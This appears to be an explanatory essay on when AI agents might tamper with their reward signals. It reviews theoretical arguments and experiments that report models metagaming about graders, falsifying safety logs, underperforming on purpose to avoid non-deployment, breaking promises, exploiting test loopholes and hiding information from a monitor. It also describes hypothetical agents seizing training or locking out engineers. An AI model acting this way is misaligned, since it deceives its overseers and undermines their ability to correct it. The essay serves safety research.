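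Cohen's argument is therefore strongest for agents that keep receiving a score and must learn from it in new surroundings. Many language models in use receive instructions instead of a score, and training may have taught them to treat an instruction as a description of what to do in the world.

### Designers who select, and algorithms that search

Some critics of Turner point out that researchers compare training methods by the reward the resulting agents achieve, and keep the better ones. Even if a single training run exerts only weak pressure towards reward-seeking, years of choosing among methods this way might add to it. Turner replies that this pressure is probably too weak to produce agents that care about reward. The problem of the red goal also applies to the critics' argument. If researchers compare methods on tasks where high reward and good work go together, the comparison cannot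 favour agents that want the reward over agents that want to do the work.

The reply from planning algorithms is harder to resist, because some systems aim at predicted reward by construction. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, explores possible continuations of a game and at each point of the search picks the move

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + u(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimated result of the continuations after move $a$ in position $s$, and $u(s,a)$ is a bonus for moves it has explored less. A simpler case is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. Nobody needs to ask whether these systems have come to value reward, since a line of code makes the comparison.

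Systems like AlphaGo meet the first condition for tampering, but this does not make them dangerous. AlphaGo's search covers only positions on a Go board, so none of the plans it compares involves reaching the computer that records the result. It also maximises an estimate. If that estimate comes from a network that has learned to recognise good positions, a tampered score would raise it only if the network had learned to rate tampered scores highly.

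The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Turner accepts that explicit reward-maximisers exist and would tamper, and his critics agree that a trained network does not necessarily maximise reward. They disagree about what large networks become after long training on many kinds of task. Turner himself gives a reason to doubt his view. If the tasks range from mazes to sonnets, training strengthens each task-specific skill only some of the time, whereas thinking about reward could help with all of them. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, makes this intuition more precise. It assumes that what an agent learns about reward in one setting carries over to others.

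### Reward as an end and reward as a means

An agent may also choose actions for their reward without valuing reward for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking *terminal* if the agent treats reward or a grader's approval as an end in itself, and *instrumental* if the agent wants approval in order to protect some other objective. Suppose a model has learned to care about collecting gold coins, now and in the future. If it realises that a low score will cause training to change this aim, it has a reason to score well today so that it will still be collecting coins next year. Turner would be right that this model doesn't value reward for its own sake, but the model would still seek it.

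An agent that seeks reward for its own sake would tamper very differently from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen, considers an agent that cares only about reward on the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used to update its weights, it would exploit the bug, even if its tests failed and the score in the logs stayed low. It would have little reason to hide this afterwards. An agent that seeks reward as a means would be more careful. A high number is useful to it only while that number protects its real aim, and people may retrain it if they notice the forgery. But it would have a strong reason to take over the training process if it could do so safely, and it might then leave the reward unchanged and prevent further updates.

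Mallen proposes telling them apart with what he calls an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated computer, and watch what it does. A model that wants only its current reward should set the reward to maximum, since it loses nothing it cares about if the developers then decide not to use it. A model with longer-term plans should decline, and so should one that also wants reward on future episodes. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* treats this last kind of model as essentially a schemer, because it too cares about what happens after the current episode.

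The model may not believe the offer, a weakness of the test that Mallen acknowledges. If developers respond to a failed test by training the model on similar offers, they may only teach it to distrust such offers, or replace a model that accepts them with one patient enough to decline.

Mallen tentatively argues that training is more likely to produce terminal reward-seekers than instrumental ones. An instrumental reward-seeker needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't". The instruction to stop is never used during training, so it might fade and leave a model that just seeks reward. He stresses that it is far from certain that either kind will arise.

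### Models that reason about their graders

Language models provide some direct evidence, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined *checkpoints* of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Checkpoints are copies of the network saved during training, and these came from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and preceded any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one example, the model had to fill in a survey for a safety board and reasoned about which answers would "maximize final reward".

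Metagaming became more common over this stage of training, in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. One narrower kind, in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of samples on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed. The model also searched its files for a supposed grader more often.

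Safety training had uneven effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in the log test, and falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In a software task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test where high scores would supposedly keep the model from being deployed, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not know whether the model stopped thinking about its grader in the log test or only stopped writing those thoughts down.

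A model may think about its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. That model represented the source of its reward and earned more because of it, although, as Turner says, a network can earn reward without representing its source.

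A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so written thoughts about graders are weaker evidence than the model's choices. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tests those choices. For example, the user asks for an even number, but a block of data after the request indicates that odd numbers are rewarded. The late o3 checkpoint followed the reward more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It did not do so when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying the block's contents. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that this would be misaligned and unwanted, and even when the hint was in a programming language known for being almost unreadable. When warned that a person would review any violation, it sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff.

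Readers of the post disagreed about whether the model was seeking reward as an end or as a means. One argued that such brazen behaviour is a fair test of this, because a scheming model would not expose itself just for a higher score. The reply was that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would notice, or that the behaviour was intended. A schemer might also judge, correctly, that no company would retrain a model over such a small offence.

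### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A model that chooses actions to satisfy its grader will behave the same as one that chooses them to carry out its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research distinguished the two by changing what the model believed the grader rewards. If the model's behaviour changes with that belief, it was choosing actions to satisfy the grader.

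The researchers gave the model the new belief by training it further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as though the belief were true. If they had put the belief in a prompt, the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on that information, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour from them.

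A further problem appeared in early trials. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it inferred that users like it too. So every set of documents sets the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants feature $f$ and the developers want its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure of interest is the difference between them, on a scale of log-odds:

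$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

One copy believes that the grader wants feature $f$ and the developers do not, and $p$ is the share of its answers that have $f$. The share for the other copy is $q$. A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful because they give more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move.

The features were style choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which was included as a control and should matter little. To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority. It did worst on the version trained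 to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the stage without safety training, using 36 separately trained copies of each and 14 sets of coding tasks. From the early to the late checkpoint, the model sided increasingly with the grader against each of the other authorities. When the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, such as users and leadership, the model's preference changed comparatively little. If the model had only become better at absorbing documents, its preference should have shifted on those pairs too. The increase was clear in short Python problems and in a task about a broken promise, but smaller and less certain in two other sets that the team examined closely.

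### The broken promise

The experiment with the most striking result tests honesty instead of quotation marks. A model can complete a coding task only with a certain editing tool, and to get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs, out of about 300 in each case, in which the model made the promise and broke it.

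| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and raised them nearly 70-fold at the late one. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, which the team picked for illustration, the model recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest answer, makes the promise, and breaks it. In the test with the safety logs, the difference was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

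The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87 percent before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it more dishonest. The effect came from the opposite belief, which cut the rate to 9 percent. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general by discussing it so much. That would affect both copies, so the comparison between them still holds, but the individual percentages are weak evidence of how often o3 would lie in ordinary use. The released o3 had also gone through safety training, which none of these checkpoints had.

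The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, it was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned test files, so in gpt-oss-120b at least, training on one way of cheating seems to have made the model more willing in general to do what the grader likes. The much smaller effect in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had picked up reward-seeking less strongly. Some of the gap between the two models may instead be because the documents were about OpenAI and its leadership.

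This last experiment is the closest the study comes to tampering. It shows that models trained to interfere with their tests become more attentive to graders, but the question here is whether a model that is attentive to graders will interfere with its tests, which the experiment does not show. Every choice in the promise task lay within what the grader was set up to judge, and the model got its expected reward by doing the job dishonestly, without tampering with the grader.

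It is also unclear how far the trend extends, because it comes from a single training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. The document training may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked, and the models often failed to recall what they had learned when tasks were complicated. If the method finds nothing in a future model, that could mean that the model does not seek reward or that the documents did not work.

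### Pursuit or habit

In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different reading of how models behave outside such experiments. He distinguishes *flexible reward-pursuit*, in which a model adapts its behaviour to whatever brings reward, from *reward-instilled reflexes*, which are habits that were rewarded in training and persist after they stop bringing reward. His example is the tendency of Anthropic's Claude Opus to overstate how well its work has gone. A model pursuing the user's approval would stop doing this once it recognised that the user disliked it. Claude Opus readily agrees that the user dislikes it, but getting it to stop is nearly impossible.

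Schoen objected that the contrastive-document study shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. Nostalgebraist replied that he already accepted this, but that such behaviour depends on the context and appears mainly where the situation resembles a graded exercise. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, not as a fixed trait. A coding agent might therefore meet the first condition when it faces a test suite, but not when it later discusses with a user how the software should look.

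It is also unclear whether the models want the grader's approval for its own sake. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team write that their results fit both terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, though they think current models are probably terminal reward-seekers. They suggest a follow-up that would instead change the model's belief about whether the grader has any power over its long-term goals. A model that believes the grader has no such power should lose interest in the grader's approval only if it sought that approval as a means to those goals.

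Even a clear answer would not be enough to predict tampering, which also depends on what the model takes reward to be. Alexander Meinke, who supervised the study, wrote in an online discussion that he makes no claim about whether a model represents reward as what the grader wants, as whatever will update its weights, or as a number at some location in memory. Overwriting that number would serve a model that pursues the number itself, but may not serve one that tries to give the grader what it asks for.

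## Condition two: the agent sees the reward signal as something it could change

An agent that chooses actions for their reward needs some idea of what its reward depends on. If it assumes that reward comes from doing the task well, it will try to do the task well, because it sees nothing to gain by interfering with a camera or a test script. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will also consider the possibility that reward depends on the signal that reports how the task is going, which its own actions might change.

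### The magic box

The argument uses a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. By stipulation, the box is always right. A camera points at the box, a text-recognition program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

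Many accounts of misbehaving agents start with designers rewarding the wrong thing. The magic box rules out that mistake, because nobody could choose a better quantity to reward than the one on the box. But that quantity still has to reach the agent through some physical process. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward.

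The interviewer asked Cohen why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that an agent is a program that picks actions based on its observations. He had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that follows it as intended, though he does not think it impossible. Language models now follow many such instructions fairly well, but they learned to do so partly from rewards, which also arrived through a physical process.

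The agent can explain its past rewards with two hypotheses. Under the *distal model*, reward depends on the state of the world the designers care about (here, the number on the box). Under the *proximal model*, reward depends on the signal that reports this state (here, the number the camera sees), wherever that signal comes from. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it.

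| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The world improves | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The world gets worse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A sheet of paper marked "1" covers the box | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, both hypotheses predict exactly what happens. Bayes' rule shows what the agent should conclude from such data:

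$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{distal})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{proximal})}\times\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is 1 as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so even a million ordinary readings would leave the agent's confidence in each hypothesis unchanged. The sheet of paper distinguishes the hypotheses, because the distal model makes the wrong prediction when the paper is there.

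No experiment could refute the proximal model without also refuting the distal one. The agent would have to receive the number on the box while the camera saw something else, but the number reaches the agent only through the camera. The designers could add another route, for example by typing in the correct number whenever something blocks the camera. The agent would then know that reward isn't simply what the camera sees, but it could still believe that reward is whatever number arrives at its computer. Cohen mentions a class of such hypotheses, including one about the number that travels down a wire after the text recognition. The hypothesis about the last step in the chain always fits what the agent observes. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent may decide that what satisfied its designers was the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that".

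Cohen finds a similar ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers people's goal from their behaviour and then pursues it. The designers hope the agent will conclude that people act to bring about things that are good for them. But people's actions also reliably cause a record of human-like behaviour to enter the agent's computer, and the agent might take this to be their purpose. It would then have a reason to seize the computer and keep such records coming. Cohen allows that an agent may find this reading less plausible from the start than the corresponding reading of reward.

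### Whether a capable agent has to ask where reward comes from

The first of Cohen and colleagues' six assumptions is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person does. In an interview, Cohen defends this with the example of an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games. The agent has to find out early in each game what brings reward, and it can draw on earlier games, so it may already suspect that a shiny yellow disc is a coin. The interviewer adds that a person asked to imitate the best possible learning agent would naturally play this way.

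The designers don't have to program this behaviour. Cohen imagines someone randomly mutating an agent's policy until it earns a high reward on difficult tasks, and he expects the resulting agent to reason about its goal as it acts. He grants that an agent with a single narrow task could do well without such reasoning.

The video games support a weaker assumption than the argument needs. They show that a versatile agent has to work out whether coins or stars bring reward, but an agent could be excellent at this and never wonder about the console that runs the game. The phrase "at least as well as a person" covers that case only by assuming that the agent would think of the camera, as people easily do.

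Some experimental evidence comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained language models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests their programs passed. The test suite was incomplete and had three known loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything the tests compare it with. The researchers used a complete test suite, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked.

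Beigi and colleagues showed each model a fixed set of programs at intervals during training. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers.

In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the ability to judge correctness appeared around training step 27, the ability to predict the evaluator's verdict around step 47, and the ability to explain a loophole around step 103. Frequent cheating began only around step 164. A submitted program counted as cheating if it scored at least 80 percent on the reward tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones. In one transcript from step 140, the model writes that its program does not sort the list as required but that the tests will accept it anyway, then submits it.

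Size made a large difference. The middle column gives the share of cheating programs for which the model answered all three questions well at the end of training.

| Parameters | Cheating programs it analysed well | Its own submissions that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Most of the change occurs between the two smaller sizes. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model also trained to follow instructions analysed 74 percent of the programs well, close to the largest model's figure.

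These three abilities also seem to affect what the model does. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with them, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 percent. The intervention also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the reward tests, so its effect was not limited to cheating.

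The larger models had learned to distinguish what is correct from what will pass, as the first assumption requires. But the questions put to them mention a limited evaluator, so a good answer shows that a model can reason about one when prompted, not that it would raise the subject itself. About a third of the understanding of loopholes that these questions brought out was missing from the models' written reasoning during training.

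The experiment also differs from the magic box example, in which the box and the camera always agreed until someone interfered. The flawed tests gave high rewards to wrong programs during ordinary training, so the models could learn from their rewards alone that passing the tests and being correct are different things.

### How strongly the agent favours the distal model at the start

If ordinary data can't separate the two hypotheses, how seriously the agent takes each depends on its initial leaning. Cohen and colleagues' third assumption is that the agent does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe this as the agent having no "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. Cohen says that whether the assumption holds may depend on both the agent and its environment.

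Cohen thinks this condition fails for a chess program. The program's distal model is that winning at chess brings reward. Its proximal model is that there is a planet called Earth, that a computer on it is simulating a game of chess, and that reward arrives when this computer records a win. The proximal model is far more complicated and predicts the same rewards. It would also be difficult to test, since the program can only choose moves. Cohen imagines the program trying to send a message to the people watching through its pawn moves. He expects a rational chess program to spend no time on the possibility.

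A rough calculation shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that an agent follows AIXI in preferring simple hypotheses, and halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to write it down. Let $g$ be the number of bits that describe chess and its rewards, and $w$ the number that describe a physical world with computers in it. The chess program's distal model takes $g$ bits and its proximal model takes about $g+w$, so the odds in favour of the distal model are

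$$\frac{2^{-g}}{2^{-(g+w)}} = 2^{w}.$$

Even if $w$ were only 1,000, which is surely too low for a description of the physical world, the odds would be about $10^{301}$ to 1.

A household robot or an office assistant, however, already has to understand computers, cameras and people to do its job, so both hypotheses include the $w$ bits. The distal model then takes $w+d$ bits, where $d$ is the number of bits needed to specify the number on the box, and the proximal model takes $w+p$, where $p$ is the number needed to specify the number the camera records. The odds in favour of the distal model are $2^{p-d}$, because $w$ cancels. If the proximal model is 10 bits longer, the distal model is favoured by only 1,024 to 1. Cohen argues, without the arithmetic, that once an agent has to model the world in detail anyway, the idea that reward follows the camera adds little complexity. Whether the remaining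 doubt is worth acting on depends on how much the agent would lose by testing it, which is part of condition three.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, also use the example of a chess player, but they expect a sufficiently intelligent one to modify its sensors so that they always report a win. They disagree with Cohen less than it seems, because their player acts by moving a limb that can affect both the board and its own sensors, so it already has to understand the physical world. Cohen's chess program deals only with chess positions, and becoming more intelligent at choosing moves would not by itself give it a reason to think about the computer it runs on.

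Nobody knows whether trained networks weigh hypotheses by length in this way, so the calculation only illustrates the argument. It is also unclear which hypothesis would be simpler for a real system. For a coding agent, "the number in the score file" may be easier to specify than "the score the designers would give after careful reading". But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what programmers want, so it may already have a compact concept of good code.

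Imperfect reward processes can overcome even a substantial bias. Suppose that glare makes the camera misread 10 of 1,000 numbers, and that the agent can tell when glare will cause an error. The proximal model then predicts every reward correctly. The distal model can survive only by treating the errors as accidents that happen once in 100 readings, and it gives the observed pattern a probability of

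$$0.99^{990}\times 0.01^{10}\approx 5\times 10^{-25}.$$

Ten predictable errors thus favour the proximal model by a factor of about $2\times10^{24}$, enough to outweigh an 80-bit prior advantage for the other hypothesis. If the agent can't foresee the errors, they count as accidents under both hypotheses and favour neither. An agent that can read its own test script can often foresee them.

### Marking false rewards as invalid

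As a remedy, the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that the designers could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that these readings don't count. The agent would then have examples of false reward and could learn that the number on the box is what matters.

Cohen asks how the designers would tell the agent that a reading is invalid. Suppose they press a button to mark it. The proximal model then needs only a small amendment, which is that reward equals the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. The amended model fits all the data, because the agent gets no valid reward while the button is pressed, so no data could contradict the model's predictions for those moments. An agent that acted on this model would have a reason to cover the camera and keep people away from the button.

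Cohen sees some promise in the idea. The button leaves the distal model unchanged and makes the proximal model a little longer. With enough such moves, designers might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to find out whether this is feasible. By the earlier calculation, a 20-bit clause would multiply the odds in favour of the distal model by about a million. But one clause covers every press of the button, so a thousand more examples of the same kind would add nothing. The designers would need many kinds of label that no single short rule could summarise.

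### Treating reward as evidence

A different objection grants that the agent knows all about the camera and denies that it would want to fool it. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, develops this view mainly as an account of people and animals. A common learning rule for reward estimates how valuable each situation is and corrects the estimate after each step:

$$\delta = [\,r + V(s')\,] - V(s), \qquad V_{\text{new}}(s) = V_{\text{old}}(s) + \delta.$$

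Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $r$ is the reward. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which gives a reward of 1. If both estimates start at 0, then $\delta = 1$, and from then on the sound predicts something valuable.

In textbook reinforcement learning, $r$ also defines what the agent is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx separates these two roles. In his account, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the agent tries to maximise. He compares this with sight. We use light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object, not the retina. Other information can also correct the signal, as when someone wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* similarly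 proposes that people learn what they value from reward the way they learn ordinary facts from evidence.

On this account, a manufactured reward resembles an optical illusion. Someone who knows how the illusion works can disregard it. The formal version has a hidden parameter $\theta$ that fixes basic value, and the agent updates its beliefs about $\theta$ using the probability of each observation,

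$$P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta).$$

If the agent has covered the camera with a paper marked "1", the probability of seeing a 1 is the same for every $\theta$. The observation then carries no information about basic value, so the agent gains nothing by forging it, just as a direct-learning agent gains nothing by forging a correction. In a forum comment, paul dfr adds that an agent unsure of its signal's accuracy has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence may show that it was wrong about what is valuable.

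This works only if the agent understands which signals are false. Everitt and Hutter show what happens to an agent that learns its goal from reward but takes every reward at face value. Their chess player can either keep the game level or lose it, and it can also set its own reward sensor. It considers two possibilities for what the designers want:

| Possible goal | Probability | Value of a level game | Value of a lost game |
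|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent loses the game on purpose and sets the sensor to 1. Only the second goal gives a lost game a value of 1, so the agent will then be certain that losing is good. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from a level game, so it prefers to tamper with the sensor. This changes the evidence to point to a goal that is easier to satisfy.

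The result is general. Let $C(u\mid s,r)$ be the agent's belief in a possible goal $u$ after it receives reward $r$ in state $s$. The only goals left are those that assign the value $r$ to that state, so

$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s) = r.$$

The agent's estimate of how well it has done always equals the reward it received. An agent that merely learns its goal from reward will therefore behave exactly like one that maximises reward.

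Everitt and Hutter's remedy is a restriction on the agent's actions. An action is permitted only if, in every state $s$ it might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

$B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe $r$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability of $r$ according to its beliefs about its goal. In the chess example, those beliefs imply that a lost game gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Setting the sensor to 1 makes a reward of 1 certain instead of 1/3 likely, so the rule forbids it. Losing without changing the sensor is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, which is less than 0, so the agent keeps the game level.

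The rule still allows the agent to learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change how likely you think it is to be there, but seeing it should. Forging a reward is like deciding to look in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

They prove that an agent following this rule has no incentive to forge its reward when it takes one action and receives one reward. In a toy world with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a forged maximum. In most settings, the agent following the rule could choose only states with an honest sensor. They leave open whether the result extends to longer sequences of actions.

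For this to work, the designers must impose the restriction on actions and supply the agent's initial beliefs about possible goals. Those beliefs must agree with the agent's predictions of reward wherever the sensor is sound. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving the beliefs from a few states that the designers know to be sound, and two well-chosen states were enough in the toy world. The designers could instead give the agent a correct account of how its actions can corrupt the signal, as the comparison with optical illusions assumes. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem directly, but they fear that such an account is too hard to specify in most cases.

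Treating reward as evidence is a good answer to Cohen and colleagues for an agent that starts with a strong bias towards the distal model, but it does not explain where that bias comes from. Everitt and Hutter warn that some possible goals may directly endorse self-delusion. If one candidate goal is "the camera should see a high number", then covering the camera with a paper marked "1" achieves that goal and is not misleading evidence about it. The idealised agent that Cohen and colleagues analyse also treats its observations as information about its goal, and this candidate is its proximal model. People can dismiss an optical illusion because they already take sight to be about objects. Similarly, an agent can dismiss a forged reward only if it already takes reward to be about something other than the signal.

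De Font-Reaulx also shows that the simpler learning rule, which involves no explicit reasoning about evidence, can reach correct estimates if the signal matches basic value on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Forged rewards are misleading in this way. An agent that forged a reward and then applied the mouse's rule would raise its estimate of forging, because the rule doesn't account for where $r$ came from. The policy-gradient methods that train language models don't account for it either.

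### Complete confidence in the distal model

Cohen grants that an agent convinced of the distal model would not tamper. In the magic-box case, it would try to make the world better, since the box is assumed to be right and the agent believes nothing else affects its reward. He adds that it might still seek power to make sure things go well. If its reward came from a person's reported satisfaction, seizing power might be a poor plan, because it might not satisfy that person.

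He doubts that a very capable agent would be so certain, because such certainty would make it worse at new levels, as in his example of the star that moves across the screen. The argument works for the star because, in ordinary play, the star is not always on the right-hand side. But the box and the camera always match as long as the channel works, so an agent with complete confidence in the distal model would do just as well on every task the designers set and would miss only the rewards available through tampering. Training for ordinary performance therefore neither favors nor penalizes this confidence, and the outcome depends on what the agent believed beforehand and on how often its reward process made errors it could predict.

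To test what happens when the errors stop, Beigi and colleagues copied the main model at about step 180, when 40 percent of its submissions were cheating, and continued training the copies with different rewards. In the copy rewarded by the complete tests, cheating fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. But this copy could still analyse about 73 percent of the cheating programs well, almost the same share as before. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, it returned to frequent cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Understanding of the evaluator declined only under random rewards, falling back towards its starting level of about 15 percent.

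Accurate rewards therefore changed the model's behavior without removing its knowledge of evaluators. A model can know how to fool an evaluator without making the evaluator's approval its goal, just as a programmer can know every loophole in a test suite and never use one. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 understood the loopholes best but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models. The quick return to cheating is a worse sign, because it suggests that 80 steps of accurate rewards had not made the main model value correctness much for its own sake, though the experiment can't show whether much longer training would.

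## Condition three: the agent can discover that tampering works

An agent may want reward and suspect that its reward depends on a signal it could change, yet never tamper because it hasn't found a way that works. It could find one by trial and error, or by predicting from what it knows about the world that an action it has never taken would raise its reward.

### Trial and error

Training by trial and error can strengthen only what the agent has already done. Suppose tampering takes ten actions in the right order, with four choices at each step, and only the complete sequence brings extra reward. The agent then learns nothing from attempts that come close, and if it acts at random, it will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts ($4^{10}$ is a little over a million).

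Real agents often do better than this, because an easy trick can lead to a harder one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to decide on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

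With standard reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Early in training, this needed little coordination between the summary and the decision. A more effective version that did need coordination appeared later. The model was evading a monitor, which is not clearly tampering, but an agent could learn to tamper through similar intermediate steps.

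The model's existing habits also affected which rewarded behaviors it discovered. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, but the model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried doing so.

A more basic limit is that trial and error needs repetition. Suppose a coding agent could permanently lock its engineers out of the training system. Practice can't make this more likely, because a successful attempt would leave nobody running the training, and a failed one would probably lead the engineers to fix the vulnerability. Trial and error will therefore mostly produce tampering that is easy to stumble on and can happen many times before anyone stops it. The more alarming predictions concern actions that have to work the first time, and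 such actions require an agent that can foresee the result.

### Working it out in advance

A planner can combine facts it learned separately. A coding agent might know from ordinary work that a script writes the agent's score to a file, and that the agent can edit files. It can then predict what editing that file would do without having done it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that realizes it can design its own update to its reward function and installs a version that always gives the maximum reward.

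Farquhar and colleagues also built a grid world in which an agent makes this kind of calculation. The agent has to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The agent gets 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. It can also push a block into the camera's line of sight, which lets it get both blocks into the hole. If the honest route takes $n$ steps and tampering takes $m$, the totals are

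$$1 - 0.01n \quad\text{and}\quad 2 - 0.01m,$$

so tampering pays more unless it takes at least 100 extra steps.

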